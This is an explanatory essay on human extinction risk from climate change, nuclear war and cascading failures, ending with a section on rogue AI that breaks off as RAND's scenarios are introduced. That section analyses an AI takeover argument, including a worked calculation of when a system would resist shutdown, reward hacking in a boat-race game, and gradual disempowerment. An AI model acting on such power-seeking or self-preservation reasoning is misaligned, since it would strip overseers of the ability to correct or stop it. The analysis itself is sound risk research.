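The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments fully meet their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of 2.2–3.4°C, and 1.9°C if governments also keep all their long-term promises. The two sets of projections aren't fully independent, because UNEP uses some of the tracker's data.

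Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8% a year after that.

Warming also releases carbon from natural stores such as permafrost. The IPCC's central estimate is that thawing permafrost will release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100 for each degree of warming. That is less than two years of fossil-fuel emissions at the present rate, so it adds only modestly to warming this century.

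Scenarios in which climate change directly causes human extinction involve warming of roughly 7°C or more. Warming that large would require emissions far above current projections, a much stronger climate response than scientists expect, or both.

### How sensitive the climate is

With no feedbacks, doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Ice melts and uncovers darker ground, and clouds change. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees through these feedbacks, the total is

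1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 1.2 / (1 − f)

An f of 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.7 gives 4°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. Equal steps in f produce larger and larger steps in temperature, which is why scientists find it hard to rule out high values of climate sensitivity. Most of the uncertainty about f comes from clouds.

The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the CO₂ in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 3°C. It considers 2.5–4°C likely (a two-thirds chance) and 2–5°C very likely (a 90% chance). Several studies from 2025 and 2026 argue that the lower part of this range is wrong.

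*Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared climate models with satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth since 2001. The satellites recorded strong trends in the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it gives off. Models with low climate sensitivity produced only weak trends in both, and every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or below fell outside the observed range.

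Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (*Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, 2026) looked at the average size of Earth's energy imbalance instead of its parts. Models with sensitivities of 3–5°C matched it best. But most of the 30 models they examined underestimated how fast the imbalance has grown, so even those that get the average right may be missing something.

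In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2025), James Hansen, a former head of NASA's climate institute, and his coauthor Kharecha say with more than 99% confidence that climate sensitivity is substantially higher than 3°C. Hansen's recent papers put it at about 4.5°C or a little more. Part of the argument is that air pollution has hidden more of the warming than the IPCC estimates.

Other evidence favours the IPCC's figure. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, combined past temperature variations with models' responses to added CO2 and produced an estimate centred on 3.00°C. RealClimate (2026), a blog written by climate scientists, showed that observed warming still lies within the spread of models with a moderate short-term response. Average warming in those models also speeds up slightly, so some acceleration doesn't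 require a very sensitive climate.

The high end of the range for climate sensitivity matters most for extinction risk, and evidence against low values makes high values more likely. The IPCC gives about a 50% chance that sensitivity is below 3°C. If scientists ruled out those values and scaled up the remaining probabilities in proportion, the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C would rise from 5% to 10%.

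More data may not resolve the uncertainty about climate sensitivity soon. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) used simulated future measurements to test how quickly scientists could learn its true value. They may determine it by 2100 if it is low, but even 80 more years of observations may not be enough if it is high.

### A worked example

The eventual warming from CO2 is roughly the sensitivity S multiplied by the number of times its concentration has doubled:

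warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

Here C is the CO2 concentration in parts per million (ppm), which was 280 before industrialisation and is about 430 now. The table shows the chance of at least 8°C of eventual warming. The chances of reaching each CO2 level are invented, and so is the 0.1% in the first row. The other two chances in that column come from the IPCC's ranges.

| CO2 level | Chance of that level | Sensitivity needed for 8°C | Chance of such a sensitivity | Chance of both |
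|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm | 90% | 8°C | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 840 ppm | 9% | 5°C | 5% | 0.45% |
| 1,120 ppm | 1% | 4°C | 17% | 0.17% |

The total is 0.71%, or about 1 in 140. Someone who used only the best estimate of 3°C would get 3°C, 4.8°C and 6°C for the three rows, and would wrongly conclude that 8°C was impossible.

The total depends heavily on both inputs. Ruling out climate sensitivities below 3°C would double it to 1.4%. If sensitivity were centred on 4.5°C, with a two-thirds chance of lying between 4°C and 5°C, the total would be about 2.4%. Raising the chance of 1,120 ppm from 1% to 10%, taking the extra probability from the first row, would give 2.2%. That would be pessimistic today, since reaching 1,120 ppm by 2100 would require CO2 to rise about three times as fast as it has in recent years.

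Multiplying the chances treats emissions and sensitivity as independent, which isn't quite right. Governments might cut emissions faster if the climate turned out to be very sensitive, but a sensitive climate would also release more carbon from soils and permafrost.

The world would also take centuries to reach these temperatures because the oceans warm slowly. Warming in 2100 would therefore be well below 8°C in nearly all of these cases. Even 8°C of warming would not necessarily kill everyone. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the risk of extinction from such warming would be about 1 in 140,000.

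### A runaway greenhouse

In a runaway greenhouse, the oceans boil away and nothing survives on land or at sea. It starts with the water-vapour feedback. As the surface warms, more water evaporates, and eventually the lower atmosphere contains so much vapour that heat from the surface can't get through it. Only the upper layers still radiate to space, and their temperature hardly depends on how hot the ground is, so the planet can lose heat only up to a certain rate. If it absorbs sunlight faster than that, it keeps heating up until the water is gone.

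Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in 2013 that a moist atmosphere can radiate at most about 282 watts of heat per square metre to space. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Adding CO2 makes it harder for heat to escape at any given temperature but doesn't directly increase the sunlight absorbed, so the planet can still reach a balance by getting warmer.

Goldblatt's team also found that an atmosphere full of steam would absorb about 294 watts of sunlight per square metre, more than it could radiate to space, so a steam-covered Earth could stay that way under today's sun. The real Earth avoids that state because dry air lets heat escape and bright clouds reflect sunlight. The team concluded that greenhouse gases could in theory trigger a runaway greenhouse effect, but that human emissions are probably insufficient.

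The geological record supports this. About 50 million years ago, in the early Eocene, the air probably contained well over 1,000 ppm of CO2 and the world was about 10–16°C warmer than before industrialisation, but the oceans didn't boil. The sun was about 0.5% dimmer then, a difference of only about 1 watt per square metre, or roughly a third of the effect of doubling CO2.

A "moist greenhouse" would be almost as bad. The oceans would remain, but the surface would be far too hot for people and water would slowly escape to space. In 2016 Max Popp and colleagues simulated one at about 1,520 ppm of CO2, with sea temperatures averaging above 55°C. But their simulated planet had no land, and the Eocene Earth seems to have had similar amounts of CO2 without becoming a moist greenhouse.

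One dissenting paper is *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025), whose subtitle calls a runaway "still possible". It estimates climate sensitivity from recorded increases in CO2 and temperature. Those records cover little more than 1°C of warming, so they are weak evidence about an atmosphere tens of degrees hotter, where the limit on heat loss becomes decisive. The Eocene is better evidence because the planet was much warmer then. This argument doesn't cover the deliberate release of much more potent greenhouse gases.

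### Heat beyond what the body survives

People cool themselves mainly by sweating, which works poorly in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Human skin is about 35°C. If the wet-bulb temperature is higher than that, the body can't get rid of its heat, even in the shade with a fan and unlimited water, and a healthy person dies within hours.

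In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some regions would begin to cross this limit at about 7°C of global warming. At 11–12°C, the affected regions would include the places where most people now live.

Later research found that the body fails at lower wet-bulb temperatures. In 2022 Daniel Vecellio and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University had healthy young adults do light activity in a heated chamber. Their core temperature began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid conditions and 25–28°C in hot, dry air. Using a model published in 2023, Jennifer Vanos and colleagues estimated that the wet-bulb limit for surviving six hours of exposure is 26–34°C for young adults and 22–34°C for older people, depending on humidity.

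The chamber experiments measured when the body stops keeping its temperature steady, which comes some time before death. Even so, deadly heat would probably arrive with less warming and cover more land than Sherwood and Huber calculated.

Even extreme warming would not make all of the Earth's land lethally hot. Wet-bulb temperatures fall with altitude and towards the poles, and the survival limit applies to people without cooling during the worst hours of the year. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that even with 20°C of warming, many coasts and some highlands would have no days above the 35°C wet-bulb limit. A limit of 31°C would shrink that area considerably, but 20°C of warming is far beyond any current projection. With 8°C of warming, northern Canada, Siberia, Scandinavia, Patagonia and much of New Zealand would remain cool enough for people to live in all year.

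The direct effect of heat on the body would not cause human extinction, because people in cool places such as Iceland, which alone has nearly 400,000 inhabitants, would survive it. Heat could cause extinction only if it killed these people indirectly.

### Cloud break-up

Sheets of low cloud called stratocumulus cover about a fifth of the low-latitude oceans and reflect much of the sunlight that reaches them. They persist because their tops lose heat. The cooled air sinks and stirs the layer below, which brings up moisture from the sea and renews the cloud. With more greenhouse gas overhead, the cloud tops lose less heat and the stirring weakens.

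In 2019, Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel simulated the sheets of low stratocumulus cloud that shade parts of the subtropical oceans. At around 1,200 to 1,300 ppm of CO2, the sheets broke up into scattered clouds. The extra sunlight warmed the world by about 8°C, on top of the warming from the CO2 itself. The sheets re-formed only after CO2 had dropped far below the level at which they had broken up, so the change would be hard to undo.

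With a sensitivity of 3°C, 1,300 ppm of CO2 would cause about 6.6°C of warming. Adding the 8°C gives nearly 15°C, more than the level at which Sherwood and Huber expected lethal heat where most people live. This is the most worrying of the three routes, because the mechanism is plausible and people could raise CO2 to the level it requires.

Carbon dioxide levels are unlikely to reach the threshold soon. If they rise by about 3 ppm a year, they will get there in roughly 2300. The threshold is very uncertain. Schneider's team modelled one small patch of cloud in detail and represented the rest of the tropics very simply. Researchers can't check the result with global climate models because the models' grids are too coarse to reproduce this kind of cloud. The real threshold could be higher or lower, or there might be no sharp threshold.

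The Eocene is close to a precedent for even 15°C of warming. Alligators lived on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, and early primates spread across the northern continents. In such a world, people could probably live near the poles and on high ground, and eventually on parts of Antarctica as the ice retreated over thousands of years. Farming would be difficult even where temperatures were suitable, because much of northern Canada has thin soil or bare rock and polar winters are dark. It may be impossible to feed billions of people from that land, but feeding some tens of thousands would be much easier.

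### The case that climate change doesn't threaten extinction

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk comes mostly from possibilities that nobody has worked out properly. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill, who like Ord is associated with effective altruism, found it hard to see how even 7–10°C of warming could directly lead to the collapse of civilisation.

The researcher John Halstead gave the most specific numbers in his 2022 report, *Climate Change & Longtermism*. He built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get that risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has used a rougher figure of about 1 in a million for extinction from climate change alone.

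Ord's figure is 100 times Halstead's upper figure, but the two may not disagree much. Ord's figure covers outcomes other than extinction and includes indirect effects such as war. Halstead estimated the indirect risk of existential catastrophe separately, with a best guess of about 1 in 100,000, and found it hard to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000. The estimates also aren't independent, because Halstead worked on the research for MacAskill's book and the people who made them all belong to the same small community.

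Their main argument is sound: life has flourished on a much hotter Earth, and some regions would stay cool enough for people. Warming would also take decades or centuries, giving people time to move, whereas soot from a nuclear war would ruin harvests within months. The argument is weaker when it claims more than survival. MacAskill wrote that even 15°C of warming would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Several climate researchers rejected that claim when the philosopher Émile Torres consulted them for an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Drought, pests or a few hot days at flowering time can make crops fail long before the heat kills them. Such failures affect how many people would die, but not whether anyone could grow food anywhere.

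Estimating the direct risk at 1 in 100,000 requires a lot of confidence in the models behind it. If there were a 1% chance that Halstead's models missed something important, and a 1% chance of extinction in that case, this alone would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, ten times the original estimate. Those percentages are invented, but estimates this low depend more on the chance that the model is wrong than on the risks it includes.

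### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that unlikely extremes should dominate how people think about climate change. His argument depends on how quickly probabilities shrink at higher temperatures. In a "thin-tailed" distribution, like that of human heights, they shrink so fast that nobody is three metres tall. In a "fat-tailed" distribution, they shrink slowly enough that extreme values stay possible.

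The IPCC's ranges imply about a 17% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4°C and a 5% chance that it is above 5°C. Many curves fit those two points. The table compares a thin-tailed curve, in which the probability of exceeding a given sensitivity drops by the same factor for each extra degree, with a fat-tailed one, in which it drops by the same factor each time the sensitivity doubles.

| Sensitivity above | Thin tail | Fat tail |
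|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 10°C | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 840 |
| 20°C | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 35,000 |

The two curves match wherever scientists have good measurements, but differ by a factor of about 40,000 at 20°C. Weitzman pointed out that observations can't easily show which is right, because extreme outcomes are by definition rare.

Economists had commonly assumed that damage grows with the square of the temperature rise, which implies a loss of about 8% of the world's output at 6°C and 26% at 12°C. Weitzman thought this was absurdly low for 12°C, when much of the world might be too hot to live in. In a 2012 paper he tried a steeper curve, with losses of 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C. In his "dismal theorem", the probability of disaster falls more slowly than its harm grows, so the expected loss is infinite and society should be willing to pay almost anything to avoid it.

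William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the harm to people must grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The economist Robert Pindyck showed in the same year that if the harm is limited, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. Reasoning from an infinite expected loss could also lead to odd conclusions, such as that the world should spend nearly all of its income on asteroid defence.

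The Eocene is also strong evidence against a climate sensitivity of 20°C. If the air then contained about 1,500 ppm of CO2, that was about 2.4 doublings above the pre-industrial level. A sensitivity of 20°C would imply nearly 50°C of warming, but the actual figure was 10–16°C, or roughly 4–7°C per doubling. This estimate includes slow changes in ice sheets and vegetation, and the continents were in different places, so it isn't directly comparable with the IPCC's range. The Eocene is not strong evidence against a sensitivity of 5°C or 6°C, which would already be very dangerous.

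Weitzman's figures from 2009 now look high. Using the studies available then, he put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C at 5%, whereas the IPCC now gives a 5% chance of one above 5°C. He is still right that a policy based on the best estimate alone ignores much of the danger, but his argument is about how much to spend on preventing warming. It doesn't produce a probability of extinction, because even a 99% loss of output, though a catastrophe without precedent, could leave many millions of people alive.

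### Climate Endgame

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp of Cambridge and colleagues argued that the worst outcomes of climate change are "dangerously unexplored". They claimed that nobody had studied the extreme cases well enough to dismiss human extinction, but they didn't estimate its probability. They wanted the IPCC to devote a special report to catastrophic climate change.

"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, reports that scientists write less about warming above 3°C than its probability warrants. It also notes that climate change played a role in all five of the great mass extinctions. It estimates that by 2070, under fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people could live in areas with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Only about 30 million do today, mostly in the Sahara and around the Persian Gulf.

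Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They objected that researchers already overuse extreme emissions scenarios, and that these scenarios have become implausible as the growth of coal use has slowed. Kemp's team answered that catastrophic risks are still neglected, and that high emissions aren't the only way to reach high temperatures.

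Many studies feed RCP 8.5 into a model and report the damage to one crop or one coastline in 2100. Burgess and colleagues are right that these studies have often presented an unlikely future as the expected one. Few studies examine what 5°C or 6°C of warming would do to the world's food supply and governments all at once. Kemp and colleagues are also right that the single-impact studies don't fill this gap, and that moderate emissions would still be dangerous if climate sensitivity were 5°C.

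The mass extinctions are weaker evidence than they first appear. The worst, about 252 million years ago, involved roughly 10°C of warming and wiped out most marine species. But some land animals survived, including the ancestors of mammals, even though they lacked humans' clothing, farming and ability to understand what was happening. Humans also live on every continent, which makes them far less likely to die out than a species confined to one habitat.

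Kemp and colleagues have shown that the evidence on extreme warming is thin, which is a good reason to distrust a figure as low as 1 in a million. But they haven't described how heat itself could kill the last survivors. Most of the dangers on their research agenda, such as famine, conflict and disease, would depend on how societies respond to warming, so someone who accepts Halstead's estimate of the direct risk could still agree with much of their paper.

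## Could nuclear war or climate change lead to extinction indirectly?

Many people would probably survive nuclear winter or extreme heat. But this conclusion rests mostly on studying each hazard alone, as if nothing else went wrong before or afterwards. Survivors of a nuclear war would face a wrecked economy, armed neighbours and any further disasters. Researchers who study systemic risk, the potential for separate failures to spread until a whole system fails, argue that assessing hazards one at a time understates the danger. The damage also depends on how vulnerable the world is when a hazard strikes.

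### The arithmetic of risk factors

A risk factor makes extinction from another cause more likely. The wiki entry *Existential risk factor* also names the opposite, a security factor, which makes catastrophe less likely. The size of a risk factor's contribution is:

added risk = P(factor) × [P(extinction given the factor) − P(extinction without it)]

Suppose a war between great powers has a 20% chance of happening this century and would raise the risk of extinction from other causes from 5% to 8%. The chance of war then adds 0.6 percentage points (20% × 3) to the risk of extinction, even if the fighting could never kill everyone. These inputs are invented, but the result is six times Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

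Ord's own estimate for great-power war is larger still. In *The Precipice*, he guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, which leaves a 15% risk without a war. If the chance of war is 20%, a war would have to raise existential risk from 15% to about 23% to account for the difference. Anyone who doubts that a war would increase the risk by about half would need to assume a smaller share than a tenth or a higher chance of war.

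Climate change could also make such a war more likely. With the invented figures above, each extra percentage point on the chance of war adds 0.03 percentage points to the risk of extinction. John Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk from climate change was 1 in 100,000, which would require warming to raise the chance of war from 20% to 20.03%. 80,000 Hours has suggested a rough figure of 1 in 10,000, which would require a rise to 20.3%. Halstead struggled to get his estimate above 1 in 1,000, which would require a rise to 23.3%.

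Nobody can measure a change of a third of a percentage point in the chance of a world war, so evidence is unlikely to show which of the lower figures is right. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the link between climate and conflict as complicated, and possibly stronger in places with existing ethnic conflict. We can infer little from that about whether countries such as the United States and China would fight.

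The formula also assumes that the factor *causes* the extra risk. A century with a great-power war would probably have poor diplomacy too, and poor diplomacy would leave the world less prepared for pandemics and dangerous technology even without a war. Comparing centuries with and without a war would then overstate how much preventing one would reduce the risk.

### Failures that spread

A risk cascade is a chain in which one harm sets off others. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys the electricity supply shortly before a deadly heatwave. They cite the financial crash of 2007–2008 as a global crisis in which failures reinforced one another across countries and systems.

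Food shortages could lead to wider crises. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four main maize-producing regions, in which the yearly chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own people, which raises prices further in other countries. Importing countries may then face hunger and unrest at the same time, with less money to deal with either.

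Trade helps with small failures, because a country with a bad harvest can buy from one with a good one, but it can make large failures worse. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare this to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is then less likely to fall, but if one falls, the rest fall too.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from October 2026, applies this thinking to nuclear weapons. Its author, Nick Ritchie of the University of York, draws on research on systemic risk, collapse, and climate and conflict. He argues that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could sharply raise food prices, knock out water and power systems, and overwhelm governments when people need them most. If so, a war that produced too little soot for a nuclear winter could still kill many people far from the explosions.

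This is a good argument for expecting more deaths, but a much weaker one for expecting extinction. A cascade spreads through the connections between people, so it does the least harm to the least connected people. Rodriguez estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and expects that more than 50 million of them would have the knowledge and resources to survive without any global infrastructure. Kemp and colleagues also expect failures to begin in one region and spread, which could give other places time to prepare.

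A scenario also becomes less likely with each uncertain step it requires. If five things must go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, the scenario has about a 3% chance of happening. The total risk could be higher because there are many possible scenarios, but a plausible-sounding one can easily seem more likely than it is.

*No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, found none that was resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need international trade and cooperation. However, the finding is mainly about how well countries would cope, and a few thousand people could survive even if their country collapsed.

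A cascade comes closest to threatening everyone when it releases a second hazard that can spread without trade links. Kemp and colleagues mapped politically fragile states against places likely to be extremely hot by about 2070, and marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The fragile states and the hot places overlapped strikingly. But the map compares present-day fragility with future heat, and a laboratory in a failing state would still have to hold a pathogen capable of killing people everywhere and lose control of it.

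### Collapse without recovery

Rodriguez defines civilisational collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, at the same time and for more than six months. Even a pandemic that killed half of humanity might not meet this definition. Rodriguez thinks the other 4 billion people would keep these systems running in some places, and most of the experts she consulted agreed.

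If everything did fail, the survivors would have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, in which they could live on food in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. She roughly estimates that these supplies would last billions of people between several months and a year. She expects violent competition over them, which would ease once there was enough for everyone still alive. The supplies might then last a population of 10–100 million between a year and a decade or more.

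Learning to live off the land is hard. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries, because they didn't know how to hunt as the Inuit did. To see whether modern survivors would do better, Rodriguez checked a bestselling survival manual for the knowledge that could have saved several such expeditions, and found almost all of it. Survivors would also have knives, matches, plastic bottles and libraries.

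Abandoned nuclear power stations are another worry, because some of the world's roughly 440 civilian reactors need backup generators to keep their fuel cool. But the Chernobyl disaster contaminated an area equal to only about 2% of Australia, most of it not lethally, and Australia has only one reactor.

Rodriguez acknowledges that this work is preliminary. She spent 5–10 hours on whether people could survive without critical systems, 2–3 on radiation and 1–2 on violence. More importantly, her estimates exclude a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation, the two main ways collapse could later lead to extinction.

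Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. Climate change could be one. A rich, well-connected world might cope with 3°C of warming, but the same warming might ruin attempts by survivors of a nuclear war to rebuild. Earlier generations have also burned most of the easily reached coal and oil, so a second industrial revolution would have to rely more on wood, water power or scrap. Survivors may also need a larger group to hunt, farm and defend themselves than to avoid inbreeding.

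The best reply is that survivors would have plenty of time to recover. Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, which makes a natural extinction risk above 1 in 87,000 a year unlikely. At that rate, the risk would be about 1.1% over a 1,000-year recovery and about 11% over 10,000 years. For most of that history people were few, scattered and without industry, so it arguably describes the survivors of a collapse better than it describes us. The first factories came roughly 10,000 years after the first farms, and survivors would already have domesticated crops, written knowledge and scrap metal from ruins. They would also inherit some new dangers, which the estimate of natural risk doesn't include.

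History gives some further reassurance, though less than people sometimes claim. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists are thought to have killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Many societies disappeared, yet millions of their descendants are alive today. But past collapses were all regional, so people could flee or trade with neighbours, and other societies preserved skills that one had lost. Kemp and colleagues urge care in drawing lessons from premodern cases.

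An estimate's cutoff date also matters. Suppose civilisation collapses in 2060, never recovers, and the last people die in 5000. This should not count towards a forecast of extinction by 2100, but it should count towards an estimate of existential catastrophe, because the loss of humanity's potential became permanent this century. Permanent collapse is therefore a good reason to expect estimates of existential catastrophe to be higher, but it adds almost nothing to the probability of extinction by 2100.

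### A weakened world and the next threat

*Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that avoids lesser catastrophes will be better able to deal with one that could end it, because it will have more resources, foresight and ability to coordinate. The argument applies even if a lesser catastrophe wouldn't cause civilisation to collapse. A world that had lost a tenth of its people might still have working laboratories and armies, but little trust or money for keeping them safe.

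The COVID-19 pandemic was a mild test of how disaster changes people's readiness for the next one. In Ord's account, countries cooperated for a few months before the response split along political and national lines. Specialists had expected a burst of spending on future pandemics followed by neglect, but in Britain and the United States even the initial spending was disappointing. But scientists developed several vaccines within a year, much faster than for any earlier disease. The next catastrophe might also bring better tools and weaker cooperation.

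Fear of war could raise the risk of extinction before any fighting starts. Governments that expect to fight take bigger risks with new weapons, partly because they think their rivals are already building them. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Ord warns that racing to build advanced AI similarly leads developers to cut corners on safety. His example is competition between companies, but governments preparing for war would have an even stronger motive to hurry.

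An actual war might instead delay advanced AI. Most of the world's advanced computer chips come from Taiwan, and a war there could destroy the factories. A large nuclear war would also wreck power grids and data centres, probably delaying the most capable systems by years. The bracketed difference in the formula for added risk would then be negative for AI, even if it stayed positive for engineered pandemics. For AI, rivalry short of war may therefore be more dangerous than war itself, though rivalry could still do some good if it pushed countries to develop better defences.

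### Assigning a death that needs two causes

Governments could try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. They would have to keep spraying, because the suppressed warming would return quickly if they stopped. Kemp and colleagues call this "termination shock" and consider it the largest danger of the method. If a nuclear war ended the spraying and the sudden heat later killed people who had survived the war, it would be unclear whether to attribute their deaths to nuclear war or to climate change.

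Both answers are defensible, but an estimator has to choose one and stick to it. In this invented example, extinction can happen in three separate ways:

| Route to extinction | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war alone | 0.1% |
| Rogue AI, with no war involved | 4.0% |
| War leads to a rushed AI system, which kills everyone | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **4.7%** |

The third route needs both causes. Its 0.6% can go in three places:

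| Rule | War | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the final cause | 0.1% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Count the first cause | 0.7% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Count what preventing each cause would save | 0.7% | 4.6% | 5.3% |

For a table that compares hazards or gives a total, the estimator should assign every death to its final cause, or every death to its first cause. If separate teams mix the two rules, they can count the same people twice or leave them out. For deciding what to prevent, the estimator should instead count each death under every hazard whose removal would have prevented it. By that rule, stopping the war would remove 0.7 percentage points of risk and stopping the AI system would remove 4.6. These figures can't be added together, because both include the same 0.6 points.

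Which label applies also depends on the problem a person is working on. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum discussion, points out that someone working on biological threats will treat great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism as one. The list of factors also has no natural end, since poor education and public indifference would both qualify. Adding up the contributions of enough factors could easily produce a figure larger than the total risk.

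A less obvious kind of double counting is adding the risk from war to an estimate that already includes it. The 5% in the first example was the risk *without* a great-power war, so adding 0.6 points gives a total of 5.6%. But when forecasters give 5% as their overall estimate, they have presumably already allowed for the possibility of war, so the 0.6 points are part of the 5% and the figure without a war is 4.4%. Ord's tenth is likewise a share of his 1 in 6 and overlaps with his figures for AI and pandemics. His 0.1% for nuclear war is therefore compatible with his much larger figure for war between great powers.

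## Could rogue AI systems kill everyone?

Some people would survive the soot from a nuclear war or the heat from climate change because neither is directed at survivors. A rogue AI system could deliberately attack people, adapt to their defences and search for anyone left. It could also use up the resources people need to live while pursuing another goal. Whether a system could do this is a separate question from how likely it is, and the likelihood depends on a chain of claims.

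### From capable systems to human deaths

The usual argument has five steps:

1. Companies build AI systems that outperform people at planning, science, hacking and persuasion, and that pursue goals over months or years.
2. Some of these systems end up with goals their makers did not intend.
3. Those goals give the systems reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. The systems succeed, and people permanently lose the ability to correct them.
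5. Everyone dies, either because a system wants people out of the way or as a side effect of what it does.

A system has a "goal" here if it picks actions that make some outcome more likely, as a chess program picks moves that make winning more likely. This doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Step 1 assumes that developers will build general-purpose systems that work this way in the real world. They have a commercial reason to, since a system that finishes a long project alone is worth more than one that only answers questions. But a very capable system could also work on one task for a week and then stop. Without lasting goals, the later steps are much less likely.

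Step 2 assumes that developers can't reliably give a system the goals they choose. They shape a modern model's goals indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can yet work out the resulting goals from those numbers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes AI as "grown rather than designed" and inherently unpredictable. In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, it learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. However, an unintended goal isn't necessarily dangerous.

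Step 3 is based on the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and time. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes a warning that, for this reason, even slight misalignment (a mismatch between a system's goals and the intended ones) can lead to power-seeking and self-preservation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 10% chance if it accepts shutdown, because someone else might finish the job. If it resists and fails, people undo its work and the chance falls to zero. Resisting is then the better choice whenever

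P(resistance succeeds) × 0.9 > 0.1

or whenever the chance of success is above 11%. A system that expected a 5% chance would accept shutdown, while the same system with the same goal would resist if it expected 20%. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

The calculation assumes that the system gives weight only to its goal. If it also gives weight to obeying people, it has less reason to resist. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a system uncertain about what its user wants has a reason to let the user switch it off, because the user's decision is evidence of those wants. That reason weakens as the system becomes more certain, or if the user often makes mistakes.

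Step 4 assumes that better planning and science would give a system enough power to defeat people trying to stop it, who would probably have AI tools of their own. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some people believe that once anyone activates a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), nobody will ever regain control of it or change its goals.

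People could also lose control without a fight. A survey respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks extinction could come quickly through rogue AI or slowly through "gradual disempowerment". In the slow version, people hand AI more and more of the economy and government until they can no longer take them back.

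Step 5 requires a reason for people to die. A system might kill them because they could switch it off or build a rival. It might also take the land and energy they depend on, since most goals would require a lot of resources. Humans have wiped out many species without meaning to, often by taking their habitat.

This argument assumes that the system would place practically no value on human life. Even a slight preference for keeping some people alive might prevent extinction, because New Zealand, with only about 0.2% of the world's land, could hold far more people than the species needs to survive. An outcome in which only that many people survived would still be an existential catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers scenarios in which "all or almost all" humans die, but only those in which all humans die would be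 extinction.

### RAND's search for a method

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether and how an AI could physically kill everyone, but not whether it would try. A collapse of society that left survivors did not count as extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

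Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would disprove it. They examined three:

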